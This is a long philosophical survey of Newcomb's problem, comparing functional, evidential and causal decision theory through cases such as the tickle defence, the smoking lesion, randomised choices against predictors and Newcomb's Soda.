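Demski replied that FDT does have a definite standard, which is expected value judged before the agent learns which situation it is in. MacAskill objected that this would have people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but tasted both kinds and preferred hummus should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy, even judged in advance, is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like, so judging policies in advance doesn't mean ignoring evidence. The advice changes only in special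 cases, such as when somebody else has already responded to the policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears to do best in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends solely on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor penalises two-boxing whatever the agent's reasons for it. A law against believing in FDT would be unfair by this standard. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critical essay on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical government that tortures people for that belief, and a reader pointed out that one could invent the same kind of law against any theory.

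The reader is right about the law, but fairness is hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The payoffs depend only on acts, yet that agent always loses. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, since the payout also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Each side can therefore define fairness so that its own theory wins.

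Schwarz also describes a case where FDT agents seem to do worse without anyone punishing them. Someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make their life miserable, though they would rather be miserable than never have existed. Their father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, this person would probably not exist, so FDT advises having them. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and has a better life.

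A reader objected that FDT still does better because it makes its followers more likely to exist. That is little help to someone who already exists and can't affect what their father did. A theory that judged only the effects of the person's own disposition wouldn't give this advice, so the case counts against FDT but not against simpler disposition-based theories.

Defenders of FDT also have an argument that doesn't rely on comparing wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, and CDT often fails to. Given the chance to rewrite itself, a CDT agent would stop following CDT in any problem where the predictor has yet to examine it. MacAskill can treat this as another case in which the best standard isn't the best procedure, just as a utilitarian might do more good by not thinking like one. Oddly, though, the rewritten agent would take one box if the predictor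 examined it after the rewrite and both boxes if the predictor examined it before, even if the two predictors were equally accurate and offered the same prizes. An FDT agent would see no reason to treat them differently.

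## Whether an agent can act against the predicted type

FDT treats a real departure from type as an accident, like a cosmic ray striking the agent's brain. Under Joyce's definition of Newcomb's problem, from a chapter in Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem*, the agent is certain that no such accident will happen. The first condition, which Gallow quotes, pairs every possible act with a brain state and requires the agent to be certain that they will do the act if and only if they were in the matching state at the time of the examination. The second condition is that the agent believes the prediction correlates with that brain state.

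The agent is certain of the link between brain state and act, but does not know which state they were in. In the earlier example, agents acted according to type 95% of the time, and departures from type accounted for 49 of the 68 wrong forecasts. An agent who meets Joyce's condition gives such departures a probability of zero, and so must attribute all 68 errors to misread brain states.

The condition restricts only what the agent believes, so the agent could still act against the predicted type and be surprised by it. Neal thinks the reference to brain states is too narrow, because a predictor might use something else, and a brain state might not be enough for very accurate predictions.

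Joyce's definition does not weaken the argument for two-boxing. All four payouts are still possible because the predictor can misread an agent's type, so an agent can find a full box and take both without departing from type. The definition matters when an agent of the one-boxing type, whom the predictor read correctly, asks what taking both boxes would have paid. The answer is $1,001,000, but the agent was certain that they would not take both. Causal decision theorists accept this, as they do when the predictor is infallible.

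### Freedom without departure

An agent who is certain to act in line with an earlier brain state may seem to have no choice to make. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) reports that Richard Jeffrey came to a similar view in later work, arguing that Newcomb problems are not decisions because the agents have so much evidence about how their actions correlate with the state of the world. Joyce replies that people who are deliberating are free to believe what they want about their own acts.

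Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why Joyce thinks this isn't a licence for wishful thinking. Under the right conditions, a belief about one's own decision makes itself true and so provides its own evidence, unlike a belief that it will rain. While an agent deliberates, their confidence in "I am deciding to take both boxes" rises and falls with how good that option looks. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain of one decision. Joyce holds that until then the agent may ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do.

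In Newcomb's problem, an agent of this kind starts out unsure what they will choose and what their earlier brain state was. If the argument for two-boxing persuades them, they become confident that they will take both boxes, and therefore that they were a two-boxing type. They can discover their type by deciding even if they can't break the link between type and act, because on this account freedom requires only that the decision respond to how the agent sees the options.

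Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that deliberating agents can have probabilities for the acts they are considering. In Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument for this uses the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that the bets people accept measure how strongly they believe something. Suppose someone offers a committed two-boxer a free bet that pays $2,000 if they take one box. One-boxing is now $1,000 better than two-boxing even according to CDT, so the two-boxer will probably switch. Because the bet itself changes the choice, the agent's response doesn't show how likely one-boxing seemed beforehand.

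Joyce answers that such probabilities are hard to measure but not incoherent. Reasoning "I'll probably do this, so I should" would be a mistake, but neither EDT nor CDT uses the probability of an act to calculate that act's value. Liu and Price think the dispute is largely about words. Joyce counts what Ramsey would call an intention as a self-fulfilling belief, and both think agents settle what they will do by making one answer true.

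But the question of whether people can know from ordinary evidence what they will do and still have to decide doesn't depend on terminology. Lewis denied that they can, saying that certainty ends deliberation. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives an example that suggests he was wrong. A close friend confidently predicts that someone will adopt a child, and the person trusts the friend's judgement. But the person hasn't decided, because they don't yet see the reasons the way the friend expects them to. As they come to see the reasons that way, they don't need to forget the prediction, which now looks even better founded.

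Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from thinking that one's decisions can't affect it. For example, a patient may have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness whatever they do, so the outcome is uncertain even though their decisions can't affect it. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are likewise uncertain and beyond the agent's control, while the agent's act can be certain and still depend on their decision.

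Hieronymi's examples are "happy cases", in which people expect to do what they have good reason to do. If a convinced two-boxer learned from a reliable source that they were about to take one box, they would be less comfortable, because they would have to expect to act on reasons they now think are bad.

### Choice as an intervention

Reuben Stern's chapter in the same collection takes almost the opposite view from Joyce's. According to Gallow, Stern suggests that people who think it rational to take both boxes should also think that the predictor may be unable to foresee their choice. On this view, a rational choice may be an intervention, an act set by something that none of the other factors under consideration has influenced. Sjölander (2026) gives the formal version in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. The modeller replaces the equation by which earlier factors determine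 the act with a fixed value, leaving earlier traits unchanged.

An agent can intervene without acting against the predicted type. A one-boxing type who intervenes may still take one box, but the act then matches the type by coincidence.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that interventions could reconcile EDT and CDT. Stern reconstructs their argument in *The Chances of Choices*. It relies on the causal Markov condition, which implies that two things are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or someone already has information about a common effect. An intervention shares no cause with the forecast and doesn't influence it, so the probability that the box is full is the same whichever choice the agent makes by intervening. EDT's formula then gives the same figures as CDT's, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing when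 the agent treats the act as an intervention, but one-boxing when the agent treats it as something the type helped to produce.

It isn't obvious why agents should think they are intervening, since Stern grants that they know the predictor is reliable and have no reason to consider themselves exceptions. Even a strong suspicion that they are intervening would not be enough to make ordinary EDT recommend two-boxing. Suppose an agent thinks that the box is equally likely to be full or empty if they are intervening, and that the predictor is 90% accurate if they aren't. Suppose also that the agent's choice is no evidence of whether they are intervening. If s is the probability of intervening, the probability of the million is 0.8 × (1 − s) higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Ordinary EDT recommends one-boxing whenever this difference is greater than 0.001, so it recommends two-boxing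 only if the agent is more than 99.875% sure of intervening.

Stern's two-boxer avoids this by applying the rules of rational choice only to genuine choices, and counting a choice as genuine only if it is an intervention. On this view, agents should ignore the possibility that they aren't intervening, however likely it is, and choose on the assumption that they are.

The original argument also has a gap. The causal Markov condition is plausible for objective chances, but an agent's beliefs can link things that have no causal connection. In Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, two meteorologists, Jim and Kim, forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. Jim gives each an 80% chance, Kim gives each 40%, and one of them is right about both. Someone who trusts them equally starts out 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai. Seeing rain in New Orleans makes Jim twice as likely as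 Kim to be right, which raises that person's confidence in bad air to about 67%. Similarly, an agent who is unsure about the underlying chances might take even an intervention as evidence about the box.

Stern closes the gap by requiring agents who make genuine choices to be certain of their chances of choosing each option. A stronger requirement, that every option have the same chance, also handles cases in which agents know an effect of their act in advance. But if genuine choosers are equally likely to take one box or two, half of them will depart from type. In a population that acts in line with type 95% of the time, at most one person in ten could then be choosing genuinely. Stern acknowledges that the requirements may be too demanding, and does not object to critics using this to argue against CDT's recommendations.

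Gallow accepts that Stern has shown how EDT's advice depends on whether the choice is predictable, but denies that this explains the disagreement with CDT. Gallow seems right, because CDT advises keeping the £1,000 whether or not the evil genius can foresee the decision. Stern's proposal is more useful to people who want to take both boxes and still follow the rule of doing whatever they expect to leave them best off. Even they may not be facing Newcomb's problem as Joyce defines it, which requires the agent to be certain that the act matches the brain state. An agent who thinks they may be intervening lacks that certainty.

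### Decisions that began before the forecast

Spohn was a two-boxer from 1976 but later changed his mind, while still considering himself a causal decision theorist. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he separates the decision, a state of mind that ends in an intention, from the act of taking the boxes, as Ellery Eells had already done. In Eells's diagram, an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. An agent who knows their own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from the act, so they should take both boxes.

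Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause, first influencing the predictor and later producing the act. If agents carry out their decisions, then deciding to take one box has the same value that EDT assigns to one-boxing. But here the decision causes the advantage, so a causal decision theorist can count it.

In the smoking lesion problem, the rational choice depends on where the decision comes in the causal order. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that someone who wants to smoke should do so. But in a variant where the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would try not to have the desire and would not smoke.

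The obvious difficulty is that many agents first hear about the boxes after the predictor has examined them. Spohn replies that an agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating, just as people who have never considered whether there are polar bears in Africa already have a view on it. He admits that this reply may be the weak part of his account. Knowing about polar bears also requires only beliefs that a person already has, whereas the choice of boxes may depend on arguments the person has not yet heard.

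Spohn's model also excludes any departure the agent can foresee, because being decided includes refusing to reconsider. An observer might see a woman sincerely promise to marry and, two weeks later, decide just as firmly against it. But when she makes the promise, she can't expect to make a second decision, since that would mean she hadn't really made the first.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to make Spohn's early decision less strange by treating a decision as a process. The predictor observes the first stage in an interview, and the process ends when the agent takes the boxes, though the agent may change their mind several times in between. The stages are connected by psychological coherence, meaning that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices mostly fit one another over time. Someone who intends to take one box but changes their mind at the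 last minute will have shown signs of it earlier, so the predictor will have left the box empty. The same is true of someone who sincerely becomes a one-boxer and then reasons that the predictor must have been convinced too.

They compare the process to a golf swing. The follow-through begins after the ball has left the club, yet golfers who plan to stop their swing at that point hit bad shots, because the two parts of the swing are not independent. They argue that agents who plan to drop their commitment after the interview will similarly fail to impress the predictor in the right way.

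The analogy works as a warning against planning to depart, but it doesn't show that a golfer who has already hit the ball well needs to follow through. If somebody grabbed the club just after it struck the ball, the ball would fly just as far. The analogy is therefore compatible with Burgess's two-stage advice.

Coherence is also an awkward basis for one-boxing, because two-boxers can be coherent too. Viger and colleagues argue that a committed one-boxer who suddenly took both boxes would be acting irrationally, because the choice would be inconsistent with their psychological history. By the same reasoning, a lifelong two-boxer who suddenly took one box would be irrational too. To recommend one-boxing to everybody, Viger and colleagues have to add that people who take one box usually end up with more money, which brings back the dispute over average returns.

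Neal objects that both accounts contradict the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a view they hold and reach a very different conclusion. This is a serious problem for Spohn, whose agents can't remain open to reconsidering once they have decided. Viger and colleagues allow agents to reconsider, and claim only that a good predictor will usually anticipate it. But a predictor who is right 60% of the time, like Gallow's evil genius, could miss many changes of mind. The lower the predictor's accuracy, the less reason there is to think that the interview and the choice form a single process.

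Viger and colleagues describe a case in which the predicted type and the act belong to different people. A contestant falls ill after the interview, and a friend whom nobody has examined plays instead. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, because the friend's choice has no connection with what is in them. They object that the usual argument for two-boxing treats the original contestant the same way. A causal decision theorist would agree that it does, since neither player can change the contents.

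### Whether prediction excludes free choice

Some people go further and argue that if something can predict an act better than chance, however hard the agent tries to outwit the predictor, the agent isn't free with respect to that act. Asking what the agent should choose is then like asking what a circuit should output after someone has wired it. On this view, an agent who does have free will can trick the predictor and should take both boxes.

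One supporting example is a prisoner's dilemma among people sorted by personality. An algorithm observes people for years and puts likely cooperators in one group and likely defectors in another. The members of each group then choose whether to cooperate, without talking to each other. If all of them cooperate, each wins $100. If only some cooperate, the cooperators get nothing and each defector gets $200. If nobody cooperates, nobody gets anything.

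Suppose a player is in a cooperators' group of ten, and each of the other nine independently has a 95% chance of cooperating. All nine cooperate 63% of the time, so a player who cooperates averages $63, while one who defects almost certainly gets $200. Cooperators who can change at the last minute should therefore defect. In the other group, if everyone else defects, a player gets nothing either way. On this argument, cooperation looks sensible only if one assumes that players can't depart from the type the algorithm found, in which case they have no choice to make.

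Compatibilists think people can choose freely even if earlier causes determine what they do, so they reject the assumption that freedom requires a break with one's past. A cooperator may think about the $200 and turn it down because they don't want to cheat the others. They still had to weigh the money, even though the algorithm predicted how they would do it. Viger and colleagues point out that someone's political views often make their position on gun registration predictable without threatening their autonomy. They add that the problem does rule out free will if it means making decisions that are completely independent of everything that came before.

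The phrase "however hard the agent tries" is also misleading when the prediction is secret, because an agent who hasn't seen it doesn't know which act would prove it wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts a rebellious man called Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. If the researchers show him a prediction, he does the opposite. Seeing it seems to change only Bob's information, not his ability to choose.

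The free-will argument is correct that nobody can reliably outwit a very accurate predictor. But if this means the agent has no choice, advice to take both boxes is as pointless as advice to take one. According to Neal, the philosopher John Mackie called the question of what to do "idle" if a person's earlier character determines the choice, though he softened this view for cases where character doesn't rigidly determine it. The compatibilist reply does not settle whether determinism rules out acting differently given the actual past.

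The argument also includes a test of freedom, under which a person isn't choosing freely if someone can predict which side of the bed they will get out of and is right more than 75% of the time over a month, with $100,000 at stake. But a person can pass this test by tossing a coin each morning to decide, unless the predictor can foresee the toss.

### Departing by chance

Neal applies the same idea to the boxes. Suppose every participant uses a randomising device whose output the predictor can't foresee. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half take one box with probability 0.2. The predictor can always tell which group a participant is in, so it predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Its predictions are correct for 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take two.

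A fifth of participants do something other than what the predictor expected from their type, even though the predictor never misreads a type and no participant changes their mind or breaks their own rule. These departures are part of the rule the agent follows.

EDT recommends one-boxing to an agent who knows only that the predictor is 80% accurate, because the expected value of one-boxing is $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both boxes. But participants who know their own rule and how the predictor uses it can work out what is in the box.

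| Chance of taking one box | Opaque box | Average from following the rule | Taking one box for certain | Taking both for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | Full | $1,000,200 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **20%** | Empty | $800 | $0 | $1,000 |

In both groups, taking two boxes now pays $1,000 more than taking one, and EDT and CDT agree. For participants in the first group, the forecast is certain to be right if they take one box and wrong if they take both. The predictor is still 80% accurate across the population, but 80% is no longer the right probability for someone choosing between the two acts.

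An agent in the first group could also ignore the device and take both boxes, which would earn it $800 more than following the rule yields on average. This is a different kind of departure, because the agent abandons the rule that the predictor read. If the predictor reads rules correctly, the agent can't plan to abandon the rule, just as it can't plan to abandon a commitment to take one box.

An agent can plan to get $1,001,000 some of the time by letting a chance device decide whether to take one box or two. If the predictor fills the box for anyone more likely than not to take one box, an agent who can choose a rule before the examination should make one-boxing only slightly more likely than two-boxing. With a 51% chance of one-boxing, the agent always finds the million and averages $1,000,490. The agent doesn't have to deceive the predictor, since even a predictor who knows the exact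 rule can't know how the device will turn out.

Nozick blocked this plan in his original article by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent randomises. Neal thinks this rule is unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. Scott Aaronson has suggested a different rule, on which an agent who takes one box with probability p finds the million with probability p. EDT then recommends setting p to 1 and CDT recommends setting it to 0, so the two theories disagree as they did in the original problem.

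An agent without a coin might decide by whether the digits of their phone number have an even sum. The result would feel random until they did the sum. But a predictor who knew the phone number and could simulate the agent's thoughts might foresee both the method and the answer, and the agent would then take as many boxes as the predictor expected.

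## What changes when agents know something about their own type

Once Neal's participants with randomising devices know their own rule, EDT recommends taking both boxes, just as CDT does. The same happens whenever agents can tell what the predictor observed about them. EDT recommends one-boxing only because the act is evidence about the agent's type, and therefore about the contents of the box. If the agent already knows their type for certain, the act gives no further evidence about either.

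*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay on LessWrong, gives an everyday example of screening off. A patient who dreads the results of a lung biopsy gives the hospital a false address. The patient then receives no bad news, but knows that the false address explains this, so the lack of bad news is not evidence of good health.

### How sure the agent has to be

Most agents would have only a suspicion about their type. Suppose that the predictor reads types perfectly, so the box is full for every one-boxing type and empty for every two-boxing type, and that people act in line with their type 95% of the time. Let q be the agent's confidence, before choosing, that they are a one-boxing type. Then

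P(full | one box) = 0.95q / (0.95q + 0.05(1 − q))

P(full | two boxes) = 0.05q / (0.05q + 0.95(1 − q))

In the first formula, 0.95q is the chance of being a one-boxing type who takes one box, and 0.05(1 − q) is the chance of being a two-boxing type who takes one box. The second formula uses the corresponding chances for taking both boxes. As before, EDT recommends one-boxing when the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001.

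| Confidence of being a one-boxing type (q) | Chance of the million given one box | Chance of the million given two boxes | Gap | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | One box |
| 0.9 | 0.9942 | 0.3214 | 0.67 | One box |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.8390 | 0.16 | One box |
| 0.9999 | 0.999995 | 0.998103 | 0.0019 | One box |
| 0.99995 | 0.999997 | 0.999051 | 0.00095 | Two boxes |

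EDT recommends two-boxing only when the agent's probability of being a two-boxing type is below about one in 19,000. An agent who is 99.99% sure of being a one-boxing type should still one-box, according to EDT, because taking both boxes would raise the chance of being a two-boxing type from one in 10,000 to about one in 530. That lowers the expected payout from the opaque box by more than the $1,000 gained. At 99.995%, EDT puts two-boxing ahead by about $53. CDT puts it ahead by $1,000 however sure the agent is.

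So EDT can recommend acting against one's type. Under EDT, an agent who is certain of being a one-boxing type, and who trusts the predictor to have identified that type, should take both boxes and expect $1,001,000.

The gaps are the same for agents who are equally sure of being a two-boxing type. Someone who is 99% sure of that and takes one box has only a 16% chance of finding the million. But EDT still recommends one-boxing, because its expected payoff is about $161,000, compared with about $1,500 for two-boxing. Ordinary self-knowledge is rarely good enough to change EDT's advice when one prize is a thousand times the other.

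The required confidence also depends on how closely acts follow types. If they match 99.9% of the time, a two-in-a-million doubt about the agent's own type is enough for EDT to still recommend one-boxing. Under Joyce's definition, where the agent is certain that act and type match, any doubt is enough, because taking both boxes would prove that the agent was a two-boxing type.

The 95% figure can hold only in a population where most people either don't know their type or don't follow EDT. If everybody knew their type and followed EDT, everybody would take both boxes, and one-boxing types would hardly ever act in line with their type.

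### Reading one's own inclinations

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey thought that a reflective agent could get the necessary knowledge by introspection. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) reconstructs their argument, the tickle defence. If the agent's left little finger tickles when, and only when, the million is in the box, an agent who feels the tickle knows that the box is full. Choosing one box or two then adds no further evidence about its contents.

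Real agents have no such finger, but Eells argued that sophisticated agents' knowledge of their own beliefs and desires plays the same role. He called this knowledge a metatickle. He assumed that whatever the predictor detected can influence a rational agent's choice only through those beliefs and desires. An agent who knows them therefore already has all the evidence about the prediction that the act could give. The million is then equally likely whichever act the agent chooses, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. This defends EDT against people who think one-boxing is a mistake, but evidentialists like Ahmed, who are happy to take one box, don't need the defense.

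One difficulty is that beliefs change during deliberation. An agent who notices a leaning towards taking only one box has reason to think that the opaque box is full. That may change how the two acts compare, which may in turn change the leaning. Jeffrey answered that only the beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation count, but it isn't obvious that deliberation ends where he and Eells needed it to.

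Brian Skyrms showed in 1982 that deliberation under evidential decision theory (EDT) may not lead an agent to take both boxes. In his model, the agent's confidence that they will two-box rises while two-boxing has the higher value under EDT, and falls while one-boxing does. He also assumed that the gap between the chance of finding the million if they one-box and the chance if they two-box shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent starts with a large gap and so moves towards one-boxing. The gap shrinks as they do, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts have equal value and the agent stops moving. If they lean any further towards one-boxing, two-boxing becomes the better act and their confidence in it rises again. The agent therefore stays almost sure of taking one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent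 who begins close to certain of two-boxing ends up two-boxing.

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's first assumption and changes the second. The gap now shrinks for as long as the agent goes on deliberating, whichever act they currently favour, because they keep learning about their own attitudes. In the simplest version, the two chances always add up to 1. With the usual prizes, deliberation might go like this:

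1. The chances of a full box are 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. EDT compares $900,000 with $101,000, and the agent leans towards one box.
2. The chances move to 0.6 and 0.4. One-boxing is still ahead, by $600,000 to $401,000, and the leaning grows.
3. The chances reach 0.5005 and 0.4995. Both acts are worth $500,500. Skyrms's agent would stop here.
4. The chances meet at 0.5. Two-boxing is ahead by $501,000 to $500,000, and the agent moves towards taking both boxes until they are certain of it.

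The final even odds come from making the probabilities add up to 1. In a fuller version, the agent can become certain that it will take both boxes and that the opaque one will be empty.

Huttegger goes past the third step because a tie doesn't show there is nothing left to learn. As long as the act is still evidence about the box, more thought might uncover what that evidence consists of. Skyrms's resting point is also fragile, since even the smallest further drop in the gap moves the agent off it. Eells had answered Skyrms differently, by giving the agent a sense of urgency that makes them avoid indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds something to EDT, so it doesn't show that EDT itself agrees with CDT.

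### What introspection might miss

The model's result depends on the assumption that the gap closes, and Huttegger agrees that it may not. The predictor might know more about how agents decide than they know themselves. Lewis made a similar objection to the tickle defence. He accepted that a fully rational agent, with full self-knowledge, could never face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who can't tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT also requires causal judgements that may be too hard for ordinary people.

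That reply is fair, but an agent facing the boxes can't tell from it, or from the predictor's overall record, whether the gap has closed. The agent would need to know what happened to people who noticed the same inclination. If past participants who felt drawn to one box found the million as often when they took both as when they took one, the inclination would screen off the act from the million. If those who took both mostly found an empty box, the predictor must have detected something that the inclination didn't reveal.

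Given the prizes, the gap has to fall below 0.001 before an EDT agent will two-box. A predictor with only slightly better information than introspection provides could therefore keep the agent one-boxing.

Huttegger describes an agent in this position as not acting "with integrity", meaning that something besides their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they endorse influences their choice. Believing this of oneself is not irrational. The belief is uncomfortable for CDT agents too, although CDT's advice to them stays the same because it doesn't depend on the gap. Huttegger adds that an agent who lacks integrity may make the right choice for the wrong reasons.

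### Choices that are out of character

There is another reason EDT may advise a convinced two-boxer to take both boxes. Suppose she thinks the predictor is an excellent judge of character and has recognized her as a two-boxer. She might still take one box in a rare lapse, but the predictor wouldn't have foreseen it, and she would get nothing. Since she expects the opaque box to be empty whatever she does, EDT recommends taking both.

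The reasoning is sound if the predictor would not foresee the lapse. But rare events can be predictable. A fire alarm is silent nearly all the time, yet someone who knows there is smoke in the kitchen can predict when it will go off. If the causes of the woman's lapse were already in her brain during the examination, a good enough predictor would have noticed them and put the million in the box.

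Whether a predictor would use a brain scan depends on its goal. Suppose 10 of 1,000 similar agents will take one box, and the scan correctly predicts 90% of each group. It misses 1 of the 10 one-boxers and mistakes 99 of the 990 two-boxers for one-boxers, for 100 errors in total. Always predicting two boxes produces only 10 errors. If the predictor wants as few errors as possible, it will therefore leave every opaque box empty. If it has to be equally accurate about both groups, it will use the scan, and an EDT agent should take one box even though she thinks she almost certainly won't.

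### Predictions based on categories

Neal makes this second kind of accuracy a condition of the problem. Neal also requires that nothing participants know while deliberating, including their memories, their headaches and the progress of their thinking, should rationally change their probability that the prediction is right, given either act. Without that requirement, a predictor could be 90% accurate in general while a particular participant had good reason to ignore that figure.

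A story by Viger, Hoefer and Viger, told at the expense of two-boxers, shows how easily the condition can fail. An oracle named Cassandra predicts the choices of contestants on a game show. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, which is the only thing Cassandra asked her about. She takes both boxes while her classmates nod, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000. Neal points out that she could have predicted this, because she knows what Cassandra asked and can see from her classmates that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She is in much the same position as someone who can see into the opaque box. One-boxing would have cost her $1,000, and EDT also recommends that she take both boxes.

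Neal then supposes that the agent has just left a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what philosophy students think. Her own choice is now some evidence of what they tend to do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if her background makes her feel unlike the other students, she may doubt that Cassandra's 99% accuracy applies to her.

Suppose 80% of the population belong to a first group, in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a second group, in which 55% do. A predictor who expects the more common choice from each group correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, the predictor can expect one-boxing from everyone in the second group and from a randomly chosen 13.9% of the first. It then correctly predicts 77% of each.

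Participants who don't know their group should use the 77% figure, and EDT then recommends one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $770,000 against $231,000 for two-boxing. If they know their group and the predictor's method, the chance of a full box is 13.9% in the first group and 100% in the second, whichever act they choose, so EDT recommends two-boxing in both groups. People almost always know their age or birthplace, but they may well not know their brain volume or which variant of a gene they carry.

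Some participants fall between these cases because they know their group but have little idea how its members choose. Taking one box is then evidence that one-boxing is common in their group. Neal calculates that if the groups are the same size and the participant starts with the same expectations about each, the predictor's general accuracy still applies exactly.

Private knowledge is harder to deal with. A participant may have had an unusual religious upbringing, or may think of an argument for two-boxing that seems too clever for the predictor to have expected. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, but it ignores a trait that only 20% of people share, and a participant with that trait should put its accuracy at about 56%. This breaks Neal's condition, but 56% is still above 50.05%, so EDT still recommends taking one box. Participants who think they are unusual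 have a reason to trust the predictor less, but usually not enough for EDT to recommend taking both boxes.

A little evidence suggests that such predictions are possible. In a 1992 experiment, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. The program didn't exist, and 65% of the participants took one box. According to Neal, a simple rule applied to their earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. The researchers found the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

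### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, nobody makes a prediction, and the type is a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, but the simplest form of EDT recommends giving it up because it is evidence of the lesion, a recommendation nearly everyone finds absurd.

The tickle defence is much more plausible in the smoking lesion case than in Newcomb's problem. If the lesion works by causing a desire for cigarettes (the "tickle"), people who feel the desire already have evidence that they have the lesion. Smoking gives them no further evidence, so EDT permits it. Neal suspects that this is too clever, and that people judge smoking to be fine because they are thinking causally. Ahmed concludes instead that a case in which the agent can feel the tickle can't distinguish EDT from CDT.

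Neal therefore changes the lesion so that it makes people more likely to adopt a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and interviews show no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. Since no desire reveals the lesion before the choice, deciding to smoke really is bad news, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

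Ahmed and Eells both rejected this kind of case. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would make people smoke even if they had never heard of the link with cancer. The two theories agree in that situation, so he concluded that the lesion must work through desire. Eells argued that a common cause couldn't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers Ahmed by stipulating that everybody knows about the link. He answers Eells by arguing that people can try hard to be rational and still choose the wrong theory, as at least one side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem has done for decades.

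Neal thinks that people should still smoke. He asks the reader to imagine noticing that people who make sensible decisions get cancer more often, because some gene affects both decision-making and cancer. It would be odd to try to avoid cancer by making decisions one considers foolish. An evidentialist could reply that this already assumes which decisions are foolish. But they would then have to explain why they abstain in this case and smoke in the other, when smoking is equally harmless in both.

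### From the lesion to the boxes

Neal moves from the lesion to Newcomb's problem through an impersonal version in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. The predictor estimates what share of the population would take one box. If the share is more than half, it fills every participant's box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants learn only that the share is, say, either 70% or 30%.

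A participant who sees themselves as typical, and starts out thinking the two shares equally likely, can treat their own act as a sample of one. Given one-boxing, the probability that most people take one box, and so that the box is full, is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

The probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 is 0.7 given one-boxing and 0.3 given two-boxing. The expected payoffs under EDT are therefore $700,000 for one box and $301,000 for both, so EDT recommends taking one box. Yet the predictor never looked at this participant and would have made the same forecast if they had stayed at home. Neal hopes that readers who would smoke in the smoking lesion problem will see that they should take both boxes here, and then in the standard problem when the predictor works from categories.

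The steps are useful because they remove the impression that the predictor is looking into the agent's mind. They don't refute an evidentialist, who can accept that the act has no influence and still prefer to be the kind of person for whom the box is full. Making the cases so concrete also risks misleading readers, because the more vividly they picture how a prediction works, the more easily they can imagine knowing what it was. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes to people who know the prediction, so some of the intuition in favour of two-boxing may come from imagining that knowledge.

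### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on timeless decision theory includes a case in which the bodily cause is recent. Participants in a double-blind trial drink one of two sodas and then choose an ice cream. One soda causes a strong desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla, but the desire is subconscious, so participants have no tickle to notice. Everyone who drank the soda that causes the chocolate desire receives $1,000,000, and everyone who chooses vanilla ice cream receives $1,000.

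With equal numbers of each soda and a 90% match between soda and ice cream, the expected payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. EDT recommends chocolate, with an expected payoff of $900,000 against $101,000 for vanilla, and CDT recommends vanilla. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* defends chocolate, but only if earlier participants knew as much about the trial as the agent does. If they chose without knowing about the soda or the money, the 90% figure comes from people acting on impulse. Someone who chooses chocolate because of an argument about probabilities isn't acting on impulse, so the choice is no longer evidence about the soda.

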